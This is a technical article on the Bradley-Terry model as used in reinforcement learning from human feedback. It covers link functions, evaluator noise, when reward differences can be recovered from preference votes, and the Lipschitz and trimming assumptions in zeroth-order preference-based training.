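# The Bradley-Terry link between reward differences and human preferences, and the error that noisy evaluators leave in recovered reward differences

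## From a choice between two answers to a difference in reward

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that assigns a number to each item, and the gap between two items' numbers determines how likely a person is to choose one over the other. Statisticians have used it to rate chess players, wines and academic journals. Developers of AI systems use it to turn people's choices between two answers into the numerical reward that training requires. They estimate the gap from the share of people who chose an answer, so any error in the share carries into the estimate.

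Suppose a language model has written two answers, A and B, to the same question. A hundred people read both, and each picks the one they think is better, without conferring or calling it a tie. Eighty pick A and twenty pick B.

Each of these people is an evaluator, and the pair of answers they judge is a comparison. The reward of an answer is a number for how good it is. Statisticians posit this number to explain the votes; nobody observes it. The reward difference, x, is A's reward minus B's. The preference probability, p, is the probability that a randomly drawn evaluator prefers A to B. The 80 per cent in the example is an estimate of p, and another hundred people might well have split 77 to 23.

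A link function σ turns the reward difference x into the probability p that an evaluator chooses A: p = σ(x). Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, require σ to stay between 0 and 1 and to increase strictly over the range of possible differences. They also require σ(0) to be one half, so that two equally good answers split the evaluators evenly. They treat each vote as a single random bit, which is a vote for A with probability p.

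### The formula in its two forms

The Bradley-Terry model is what results when the link is the logistic function. In the older notation every item i has a positive strength p_i (the subscript marks a strength; plain p remains the preference probability), and the probability that an evaluator picks i over j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 1 four times in five. Machine-learning papers mostly write the formula with rewards, which may take any value, positive or negative:

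P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The strength and reward versions of the Bradley-Terry model are the same formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the second from the first by setting p_i = e^(r_i), which makes a reward the logarithm of a strength. The fraction p_i / (p_i + p_j) becomes e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives 1/(1 + e^(r_j − r_i)), which is σ(r_i − r_j).

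The relation is easier to see in odds. The odds of i over j are the probability that an evaluator picks i divided by the probability that they pick j, or p/(1−p). In strengths this ratio is p_i/p_j, and in rewards it is e^x. Taking logarithms gives the inverse link,

x = ln(p/(1−p)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of one answer minus the reward of another is just the log-odds that an evaluator prefers the first. Each extra unit of difference multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72.

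| Reward difference x | Odds of A over B | Preference probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.998 |

Negative differences mirror these values, so p is 0.12 at x = −2. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes the choice of 23 evaluators in a hundred, while raising it from 4 to 6 changes the choice of fewer than two.

We can estimate x by working backward from the votes on A and B. A received 80 votes out of 100 and B received 20, so the odds are 4 and the estimate of x is ln 4, about 1.39. Sixty votes for A would have given ln 1.5, about 0.41, and ninety-five would have given ln 19, about 2.94.

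Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a real case with the same split. Otto Dykstra had published the data in 1960, from a taste test of four variations of one product. The second variation was preferred to the first in 112 of 140 judgments, or 80 per cent, so those votes alone put the difference at 1.39. Bradley fitted strengths to all 372 judgments together and got 0.519 for the second variation and 0.108 for the first. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.57, which differs from 1.39 because the fitted strengths also have to account for the votes on the other pairs. Nobody had compared the third variation with the fourth, but their fitted strengths, 0.229 and 0.143, predict that about 62 per cent of judgments would favour the third.

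Such a prediction assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 4, and B beats C at odds of 3, then A must beat C at odds of 12, or about 92 votes in a hundred. The corresponding reward differences add. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this requirement in 1955. People's preferences may not meet it. Four items form six pairs, which could have six unrelated preference probabilities, but the model has only three free parameters to fit them. Bradley tested the restriction on the taste data and found no sign of misfit, and he reported that in his experience of food and consumer tests the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the tasters whenever that item came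 up. However, variations of a single food product are probably easier to fit than long answers to a question, which can differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other respects at once.

### Why only differences are recoverable

Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the difference at 1.39 and p at 0.80. For any constant c, (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j, so no number of votes can distinguish a set of rewards from the same set with c added to every reward. If evaluators only compare answers to the same question, the constant can even differ between questions. The votes may show that A is 1.39 better than B, and that an answer to a different question is 0.4 better than its rival, but not which question got the better answers.

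Strengths have the same freedom in the form of a common multiplier, since doubling every p_i leaves p_i/(p_i + p_j) unchanged. Getting definite numbers therefore requires a convention. Bradley made the strengths sum to 1. The usual choice today, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, is to make their logarithms sum to zero. These conventions are harmless as long as nobody reads meaning into the zero point. A zero or negative reward does not mean that an answer is worthless or bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises judging a network trained on comparisons by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

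Unlike adding a constant to every reward, multiplying every reward by a constant changes the predicted preferences. Doubling every reward raises x from 1.39 to 2.77 and p from 0.80 to 0.94. The votes therefore determine the scale of the rewards, but only because the logistic function is defined with a fixed steepness, so that each unit of reward difference multiplies the odds by e. Chess federations use the same curve with a different unit. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so one Bradley-Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points.

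A reward difference of 1.39 therefore measures only how evaluators divide between the two answers, not money or harm avoided. A trivial improvement that nearly everybody notices gets a larger reward difference than a vital one that half of the evaluators miss.

### Where the model came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. His *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) applied the formula to the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, who dates the paper to 1928, remarks that Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and that the statisticians who worked on the subject in the 1950s did not cite him and may not have known of him. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had separately developed a closely related model. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment*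 (1927) converts the proportion of judgments that favour one handwriting specimen over another into a distance on a psychological scale, using the normal curve where Zermelo used the logistic. Thurstone first considered a single observer who judges the same pair many times and is not consistent. He then extended the method to a group of people who judge each pair once, which he thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way".

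Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the formula again in 1952, for experiments on taste, where no measuring instrument exists and tasters' palates soon tire. In one of their examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the pork from diet one in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven. The pooled votes gave no clear sign that the diets differed, because the two judges' preferences largely cancelled out. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce gave a more principled argument for the formula. His choice axiom covers choices from sets of any size and amounts to requiring that the relative odds of choosing two items stay the same whatever else is on offer. If choices satisfy the axiom, every item has a strength, and people choose each item with probability proportional to its strength.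 For a set of two items, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula, which some authors therefore call Bradley-Terry-Luce.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback uses it

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its actions or answers. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers estimate it from people's choices. Zhang and Ying describe the usual three steps. Developers first pre-train a policy. They then collect pairs of its outputs, ask evaluators which output in each pair is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, they train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

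In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. Evaluators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and marked the better clip. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward function. The system predicted the evaluators' choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards summed over each clip. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, the researchers shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

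The procedure is much the same for language models. In the common design, which Lambert describes, a language model has a small extra layer that outputs one number for a question and an answer. For every labelled pair, the training program computes a loss of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.22 if the chosen answer scores 1.39 higher than the rejected one, and 1.61 if it scores 1.39 lower. Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs. For the single pair A and B, with eighty labels one way and twenty the other, the minimum is at a gap of exactly ln 4, the same value the inverse link gave. A real reward model fits thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, so it generally won't match the inverse link's value for each pair.

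The formula is still in everyday use. *Users as Annotators* (2025) presents it as the common foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback and of direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits one Bradley-Terry reward model per user, where most earlier work fitted a single model to everybody's choices. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

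Zhang and Ying apply the link more literally, without training a reward model. The training program makes a slightly altered copy of the policy and lets both versions act. M evaluators then judge each resulting pair of outputs, and the program applies the inverse link to the share who favoured the altered version. The average of the recovered differences indicates whether the alteration was an improvement, and by how much, and the program adjusts the policy accordingly. The calculation shown with the eighty votes therefore supplies the training signal directly, with no reward model to smooth out a bad estimate.

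The reliability of a figure like 1.39 depends on whether the link is correct and on how well a few votes measure p. Under the logistic link, a 98 per cent majority implies a reward difference 2.8 times as large as an 80 per cent majority does. Under a link based on the normal curve, the ratio is 2.4, and extra votes on those two pairs would not show which link is correct. Sampling error would remain even if the link were perfect. When p is 0.80, a panel of ten evaluators splits exactly eight to two only about 30 per cent of the time. If seven of the ten choose A, the estimate of x is 0.85, and if nine do, it is 2.20.

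## Link functions and the randomness they assume

The hundred evaluators all read the same two answers, but eighty chose A and twenty chose B. Every link function rests on an assumption about why people split this way.

The usual assumption is the random utility model, which goes back to Thurstone. In this model, an evaluator's impression of each answer equals the answer's reward plus private noise, and the evaluator picks the answer with the higher total. Zhang and Ying describe the reward as the part of the utility that everybody shares and the noise as the part unique to each person. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) writes the total for item i as X_i = θ_i + ζ_i, where θ_i is a fixed score and the noise terms ζ_i are independent draws from one distribution. The rewards then determine which answer the majority prefers, and the noise distribution determines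 how large that majority is.

### The link as the distribution of a noise difference

Call the two noise terms ε_A and ε_B. An evaluator picks A when

r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B,

which is the same as ε_B − ε_A < r_A − r_B. The right-hand side is the reward difference x, so

p = P(ε_B − ε_A < x).

The link σ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, which means σ(x) is the probability that the noise difference is below x. If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, B wins only when the noise favours B by more than 1, so A wins with probability σ(1).

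Any amount an evaluator adds equally to the scores of both answers cancels, just as a constant added to every reward does, so a generous evaluator votes as a strict one would. If ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, their difference is distributed symmetrically around zero, so σ(0) is one half and the curve is symmetric about that point.

The term "link function" came to this field from research on duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains that the function is so named because it links hidden utilities to the probabilities of winning.

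### Gumbel noise gives the logistic link

The Gumbel distribution, also called the extreme value or double exponential distribution, is a bell curve with a long upper tail. In its standard form, the probability that the noise is at most g is exp(−e^(−g)). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sketches a derivation of the Bradley-Terry model from this formula, treating the evaluator's choice as a race between two alarm clocks to ring first.

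1. Let T = e^(−ε), where ε is standard Gumbel noise. T exceeds t exactly when ε is below −ln t, and the probability of that is exp(−e^(ln t)) = e^(−t). This is the exponential distribution with rate 1, which describes the wait for an alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment.
2. Apply the same transformation to the evaluator's whole impression of A. The result, e^(−(r_A + ε_A)), equals T_A divided by e^(r_A), which is the waiting time for an alarm with rate e^(r_A). The same holds for B. A higher total means a shorter wait, so the evaluator's favourite is the answer whose alarm rings first.
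3. If the alarms have rates a and b, the probability that the first one wins is the integral of a·e^(−at)·e^(−bt) over all times t from zero upwards. The factor a·e^(−at) is the density for the first alarm ringing at time t, and e^(−bt) is the chance that the other is still silent. The integral is a/(a + b).
4. Putting in the rates gives e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The rates of the alarms are the strengths of the older notation.

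Lecture notes from EPFL give the link for noise of any size. If both noise terms have scale parameter μ, the link is 1/(1 + e^(−μx)) and each term has a variance of π²/(6μ²), so a larger μ means less noise and a steeper curve. With μ = 1, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the estimated lead of 1.39 for A is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

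The Bradley-Terry model measures reward in units of evaluator noise. If the same evaluators read both answers more carefully and their noise halved, their votes would look as if both rewards had doubled, although neither answer had changed.

A good fit of the Bradley-Terry formula does not show that evaluators' noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Votes on pairs give evidence only about the distribution of the difference between the two items' noise terms. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise makes Thurstone's model equivalent to Luce's choice axiom, then proves that for pairs of items other noise distributions do too. A later note by Yellott contains two noise distributions of different shapes that predict identical choices even among three items. Many people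 still start from Gumbel noise, and *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) says the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings, is popular because it is easy to work with.

### Normal noise gives the probit link

Thurstone's own assumption was normal noise. Let the noise for A have standard deviation s_A and the noise for B have standard deviation s_B, and let the two be independent. The difference of two independent normal variables is again normal, and the variances add. Hence

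p = Φ(x / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If every item has the same noise, the square root is a constant, and a suitable choice of unit makes it 1. What remains is the probit link, σ(x) = Φ(x).

The general formula shows how much depends on the assumption that every item has the same noise. Suppose two pairs of answers each have a reward difference of 1. In one pair the noise difference has a standard deviation of 1, and 84 per cent of evaluators pick the better answer. In the other, perhaps because both answers are long and technical, the standard deviation is 2, and only 69 per cent do. No single link function fits both pairs, because its only input is the reward difference. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* uses a normal model in which the noise can vary from item to item. The Bradley-Terry model does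 not allow this variation, so a developer who inverts its link will infer a smaller reward difference for the noisier pair.

### Linear, Cauchy and Weibull links

If the noise difference is uniform, meaning that every value between two limits is equally likely, the link is a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use this link for some of their simulated evaluators, in the form

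σ(x) = max{min{γx + 0.5, 1}, 0}.

The constant γ measures how discerning the evaluator is. Once the reward difference x passes 1/(2γ), the evaluator always chooses the better answer, so a larger difference has no further effect. Some researchers avoid these flat regions by restricting the rewards. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) keeps all utilities between 0 and 1. With γ equal to one half, the preference probability then reaches 0 or 1 only at the largest possible difference.

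The Cauchy link, σ(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, comes from a noise difference with very heavy tails. It suits evaluators who occasionally misjudge an answer badly, for example because they misread the question. A few of them still choose the worse answer even when the reward gap is very large.

Zhang and Ying's earlier paper also uses a Weibull link, σ(x) = 2^(−2^(−x)). This curve is asymmetric, rising quickly from 0 on the left and approaching 1 slowly on the right.

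The units of these links are not comparable, because each formula assumes its own amount of noise. Their shapes can be compared more fairly by finding the reward difference at which each link predicts that 80 per cent of evaluators choose the better answer, tripling that difference, and comparing the resulting predictions.

| Link | Formula σ(x) | Votes for the worse answer, per thousand, at triple the difference |
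|---|---|---|
| Linear | γx + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Probit | Φ(x) | 6 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 15 |
| Weibull, for positive x | 2^(−2^(−x)) | 23 |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(x)/π | 76 |

All five links give a probability of one half when the two rewards are equal, and all give the better answer more than one half when they differ. The links differ in how fast the probability of preferring the worse answer falls as the reward difference grows, and estimates of large reward differences depend on that rate.

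The choice of link matters much less near x = 0, where each curve is nearly a straight line. There p ≈ 1/2 + σ′(0)·x, where σ′(0) is the slope at zero. The slope is 1/4 for the Bradley-Terry model, 0.40 for the probit and 0.32 for the Cauchy link, but rescaling x removes these differences. According to Zhang and Ying, the Bradley-Terry and probit models are often the most accurate and the easiest to implement when the utilities are close.

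### What the usual conditions exclude

Theorems about learning from preferences seldom depend on a link's exact formula, but they do require certain properties, such as that the link be strictly increasing. A strictly increasing link has no flat stretches like those of the linear link, where reward differences of 3 and 5 may both produce a unanimous vote. It also prevents evaluators from becoming more likely to prefer an answer as the answer gets worse.

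The condition σ(0) = 1/2 rules out a bias towards either position. If two answers were equally good but 55 per cent of evaluators picked whichever they read first, the inverse Bradley-Terry link would give a reward difference of 0.20 in favour of the first answer. The complementary log-log model, which Zhang and Ying also list, has the standard form σ(x) = 1 − exp(−e^x). This equals 0.63 at zero, so the model violates the condition unless the curve is shifted.

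Many authors add the symmetry condition σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), which means that swapping the two answers swaps their vote shares. Setting x = 0 gives σ(0) = 1/2, so symmetry is a stronger requirement than σ(0) = 1/2 alone. Zhang and Ying adopt it in *Sign-SZPO* to keep the presentation simple, and remark that most links in the literature satisfy it. Their Weibull link equals 1/2 at zero but is not symmetric in this sense.

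To illustrate that asymmetry, let x be the reward of the answer shown second minus the reward of the answer shown first. When x = 1, evaluators choose the second answer with probability 2^(−1/2), or 71 per cent. When x = −1, they choose it with probability 2^(−2), or 25 per cent, so the better answer, now shown first, wins 75 per cent of the votes. When the rewards differ by 2, the better answer wins 84 per cent of the votes if it is shown second and 94 per cent if it is shown first. These evaluators split evenly over equal answers but pick the better one more often when it comes first, which is the effect that Zhang and Ying wanted to capture.

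Noise on the first answer alone can produce this pattern, but independent noise drawn from the same distribution for both answers cannot, because the difference between the two noise terms is then always symmetric. The Weibull formula is the cumulative distribution function of a Gumbel variable, scaled and shifted so that its median is zero. If evaluators judge the second answer exactly but remember the first with this noise, the long upper tail makes them occasionally overrate the first answer by a great deal. This can produce a wrong vote when the first answer is worse, but does no harm when it is better.

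Showing every pair in both orders equally often restores the symmetry. The better answer then wins 73 per cent of the votes at a reward difference of 1 and 89 per cent at a difference of 2, both within one percentage point of what the logistic link predicts. But a developer who always puts the new policy's answer second would get the lopsided curve, perhaps without knowing it.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, require that σ(0) = 1/2 and that the slope of σ is at least some α > 0 across the range of possible reward differences. Their reason for the second requirement involves evaluators who make no mistakes.

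### One inconsistent person or a divided population

The random utility model does not specify where the noise comes from. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, mention that judgments vary because different individuals make them and because a single individual finds it hard to stay consistent over a series of judgments. So a preference probability of 0.80 can mean that one person, asked repeatedly with no memory of the earlier answers, would choose A four times in five, or that four people in five would always choose A.

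In one hypothetical town, every inhabitant picks A over B with probability 0.80 on every occasion. In another, 80 per cent of the inhabitants always pick A and the rest always pick B. If a hundred people drawn at random from either town vote once each, the number of votes for A follows the same distribution, centred on eighty, so the votes can't show which town they came from. Asking everyone a second time would show it, because only 68 per cent of people in the first town would repeat their first choice (0.80² + 0.20²), while everyone in the second would.

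When different people each judge a pair once, their choices measure the population's share, which is the average of each person's own probability of choosing A. Zhang and Ying's method uses the preference probability in this sense, treating the noise as varying across a population of decision-makers. In reality, the randomness probably comes both from differences between people and from noise in each person's choices. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models both, with voters who have different utilities and rank the candidates noisily.

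In the uniform town, the number 1.39 describes how each inhabitant feels about the two answers. In the divided town, it is only the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of the two camps, whose members might care a great deal or hardly at all. It also matters whether the judgments come from one person or many, because a hundred judgments from one person would give about eighty votes for A in the uniform town but either a hundred or none in the divided one. Similarly, when a language model stands in for human evaluators, a hundred samples from that model measure how consistent it is and don't measure how people divide.

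### An evaluator without noise

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* uses a parameter β for the precision of its voters. It plays the same role as μ above, so a larger β means less noise. At a reward difference of 0.1, the better answer gets 52 per cent of the votes if β is 1, 73 per cent if β is 10, and almost all of them if β is 100. As β goes to infinity, the curve becomes a step, σ(x) = ½(1 + sign(x)), which is 1 for every positive difference and 0 for every negative one.

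An evaluator with a step link always picks the better answer, but we cannot recover the size of the reward difference from its votes. Differences of 0.1 and 10 both produce a unanimous vote. The step function has no inverse, because a share of 100 per cent is compatible with any positive difference x.

Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues shows that this loss can make the best policy impossible to identify. In their example, a system must choose between two actions that lead to three possible end states, which can be thought of as an excellent, a plain and a poor answer to a question. A bold policy gives the excellent or the poor answer with equal probability, and a steady policy always gives the plain one. Noiseless evaluators unanimously rank excellent above plain and plain above poor. Two quite different sets of rewards fit these preferences perfectly.

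| | Rewards, version 1 | Rewards, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain answer | 0 | 0 |
| Poor answer | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average for the bold policy | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average for the steady policy | 0 | 0 |

The steady policy is best in version 1 and the bold policy is best in version 2. A million more votes would not help, because they would give the developer no new information. Comparing the two policies' answers directly would not help either. The bold policy wins when it happens to produce the excellent answer and loses otherwise, so the result is an even split in both versions.

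The order of the three answers would be enough if the system could pick one of them. But the bold policy risks a poor answer for a chance at an excellent one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the two gaps compare in size. Most real policies face the same tradeoff, because they answer many questions and a change to the policy usually improves some answers and worsens others.

If the evaluators have ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, the excellent answer in version 1 gets 62 per cent of the votes against the plain one, and the plain answer gets 73 per cent against the poor one. In version 2 these figures are swapped. People make more mistakes when two answers are close, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the answers are. With enough evaluators, a developer can therefore tell which version is true and choose the right policy.

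Too much noise also makes the size of a reward difference hard to measure. If β were 0.01, the two majorities would be 50.12 and 50.25 per cent, and a panel would need about 160,000 people just to reduce its sampling error to the gap between them. If β were 20, both majorities would be practically unanimous, as with the step function. The size of a reward difference is measurable only when the noise is moderate, or comparable to the difference itself. When the difference is much larger than the noise, ordinary evaluators behave almost like noiseless ones. At a reward difference of 6, only about one in four hundred evaluators with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise picks the worse answer, so a small panel will nearly always be unanimous.

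Precise evaluators do help a method that needs only the direction of a difference. Like the earlier algorithm that inverts the link, the algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* tests a slightly altered policy against the old one, but it takes only a majority vote on which policy produced the better batches of outputs. Zhang and Ying find that the error of this vote shrinks as the link approaches a step function. This is consistent with Lemma 3 because their evaluators judge the average reward of a whole batch, and so weigh large gaps against small ones before they vote. Zhang and Ying prefer small batches because, they concede, people may not be able to do this accurately for large ones.

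They also suggest building a sharper evaluator by polling several and keeping only the majority's verdict. This is sensible for finding the direction of a reward difference but harmful for measuring its size. If 101 evaluators each favour A with probability 0.60, the majority favours A 98 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.80 it practically always does. Storing the winner without the count therefore makes an informative panel behave almost like the noiseless evaluator.

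### Preferences that no reward can represent

Every link model, whatever noise it assumes, requires each answer to have a reward, and some patterns of votes don't fit any set of rewards. Suppose that one third of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under an increasing link with σ(0) = 1/2, A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. No rewards satisfy all three conditions, although each person's own ranking could come from rewards. Wang and colleagues treat such cases separately, as general preferences, for which an optimal policy in the usual sense does not exist. They look instead for a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. In the example, that policy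 picks one of the three answers at random with equal probability.

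## The inverse link and why its slope must be bounded

Suppose only ten evaluators read answers A and B, and the preference probability is 0.80 as before. The chance that all ten pick A is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If they do, the observed share is 1, the odds are ten to zero, and the inverse Bradley-Terry link gives an infinite reward difference, although the true one is 1.39.

Averaging over many pairs of outputs, as Zhang and Ying do, does not remove an infinite estimate, because a single one makes the average infinite. If a thousand pairs all resembled A and B, about 107 of the panels would be unanimous, and each of those would give an infinite estimate. If two panels are unanimous in opposite directions, the average is undefined. Larger panels are unanimous less often, but how much less depends on the pair. With a hundred evaluators, unanimity practically never happens at p = 0.80,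 but it happens in 16 per cent of panels when the reward difference is 4 and in 78 per cent when it is 6.

Nearly unanimous panels have a milder version of the same problem. In a panel of a hundred, the fifty-first vote for A raises the estimate from 0 to 0.04, while the ninety-ninth raises it from 3.89 to 4.60, nearly eighteen times as much. The increases differ because the slope of the inverse link, ln(p/(1−p)), is 1/(p(1−p)). This slope is 4 at p = 0.50, 6.25 at 0.80 and 51 at 0.98, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Theorists who invert the link therefore assume that preference probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

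### The assumptions

Zhang and Ying begin with a limit on rewards. They assume that every trajectory (the full record of what a policy did in one attempt) has a reward between 0 and H, so no reward difference is larger than H in either direction. In their paper H is also the number of steps in an attempt, because they scale the average reward per step to lie between 0 and 1. They then make two assumptions about the link:

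- **Assumption 1.** σ takes values within [0, 1] and is strictly increasing on [−H, H], with σ(0) = 1/2.
- **Assumption 2.** The inverse link is L-Lipschitz continuous on [Δ, 1−Δ], where Δ = min{σ(−H), 1 − σ(H)}.

A function f is L-Lipschitz on an interval if |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for any two points a and b in the interval, so a line through any two points on its graph is never steeper than L. If the inverse link is L-Lipschitz, the error in the estimated reward difference x is at most L times the error in the share. For example, if L is 10 and the share is off by five percentage points, the estimate of x is off by at most 0.5.

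Because rewards are bounded, p lies between σ(−H) and σ(H), an interval contained in [Δ, 1−Δ]. The function σ is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse, and since σ(0) = 1/2, an even split again corresponds to equal rewards. The Lipschitz condition on the inverse means that a small error in the share causes only a small error in the reward difference.

The probability p = σ(x) needs to stay at least Δ away from 0 and 1, for some Δ > 0. The phrase "within [0, 1]" adds nothing, because every probability satisfies it, even under the step link of a noiseless evaluator. The logistic curve never reaches 0 or 1, but it comes arbitrarily close unless x is limited. Limiting |x| to a finite H guarantees the margin. With H = 3, Δ is 0.047, which assumes that about one evaluator in 21 would pick the worst possible answer over the best.

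Under the Bradley-Terry model, Assumption 2 holds automatically once H is finite. Other links can violate it in the middle of the range. For example, evaluators who barely notice small differences might have the link σ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x³, with H = 1. This link is strictly increasing and stays between 0.1 and 0.9, but its slope is zero at x = 0. When two answers are equally good, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the share becomes an error of 0.14 in the reward difference. Smaller errors grow by even larger factors, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.

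### The same condition as a lower limit on the slope

The requirement of Wang and colleagues that σ′(x) ≥ α > 0 on [−H, H] is this condition seen from the other side. Take two reward differences x > y. If the slope is at least α everywhere between them, then σ(x) − σ(y) ≥ α(x − y), and dividing by α gives

x − y ≤ (1/α)·(σ(x) − σ(y)).

This is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1/α. Conversely, if the inverse is L-Lipschitz, σ must rise by at least (x − y)/L between any two points x > y, so its slope is at least 1/L wherever it has one.

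The equivalence is exact when the link is symmetric. For an asymmetric link, the interval from Δ to 1−Δ can be wider than the range of probabilities that actually occur, so Zhang and Ying call the assumption of Wang and colleagues slightly weaker than their own, but the gap can be larger than that. With Zhang and Ying's Weibull link and H = 3, the preference probability runs from 0.004 to 0.917, and the slope of the inverse never exceeds 67 on that range. Because Δ is 0.004, Assumption 2 also covers probabilities up to 0.996, where the slope reaches about 370.

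### How large L gets

For the logistic link, L has a simple formula. The slope of the curve is

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)).

The denominator is smallest at x = 0 and grows in both directions, so the curve is flattest at the two ends of the range, x = H and x = −H. The inverse is steepest there, which gives

L = e^H + 2 + e^(−H).

Once H exceeds 2 or 3, the first term dominates, and each further unit of reward range multiplies L by nearly e.

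Other links give very different constants. To compare them, the table below scales each link so that a reward difference of 1.39 gives the better answer 80 per cent of the votes, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward range H | Δ, logistic | L, logistic | L, probit | L, Cauchy | L, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 16 | 4.6 |
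| 3 | 0.047 | 22 | 22 | 31 | no inverse |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 150 | 410 | 81 | no inverse |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 420 million | 320 | no inverse |

For the probit link, L grows like e raised to a multiple of H², because normal noise almost never produces an error large enough to cause a wrong vote on a lopsided pair. Cauchy noise produces such errors more often, so its L grows only like H². The linear link has a constant, modest slope until it reaches 1 at a difference of 2.3, after which it is flat and Assumption 1 fails. Links that look nearly interchangeable at H = 2 have values of L that differ by a factor of more than a million at H = 10.

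At H = 5, the logistic link has an L of 150, so an error of one percentage point in the share could shift the estimate by as much as 1.5. This worst case applies only to pairs at the edge of the range. For the pair A and B, where p is 0.80, the same error shifts the estimate by about 0.06. But the leading term of Zhang and Ying's error bound is proportional to L, so if even one pair of very unequal answers is possible, the guarantee is weaker for every pair.

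The noise level matters as much as the range. Wang and colleagues give the logistic link a scale parameter η, which plays the same role as μ and β earlier, and find that the link's smallest slope is of the order of ηe^(−ηH). Written out in full, the constant is

L = (e^(ηH) + 2 + e^(−ηH))/η.

With H = 5, L is about 43 for η = 0.1, 150 for η = 1 and 11,000 for η = 2. L is smallest, about 22, at η = 0.31, where evaluators split roughly 82 to 18 on the most unequal pair of answers. Evaluators more discerning than this would choose the better answer more often, but L would be larger. This quantifies the earlier observation that moderate noise is best for measuring the size of a reward difference.

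### Trimming

Even if every true preference probability lies between Δ and 1−Δ, the observed share of a small panel can fall outside. Zhang and Ying deal with this by trimming:

1. Count the votes for the first item and divide by M, the number of evaluators.
2. If the share is above 1−Δ, replace it with 1−Δ. If it is below Δ, replace it with Δ. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Apply the inverse link to the result.

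With the logistic link and H = 3, if a panel of ten votes unanimously for A, trimming cuts the share from 1 to 0.953. The estimate of x is then 3, the largest reward difference that the developer considers possible, instead of infinity. Nine votes out of ten still give 2.20, because 0.9 is inside the interval.

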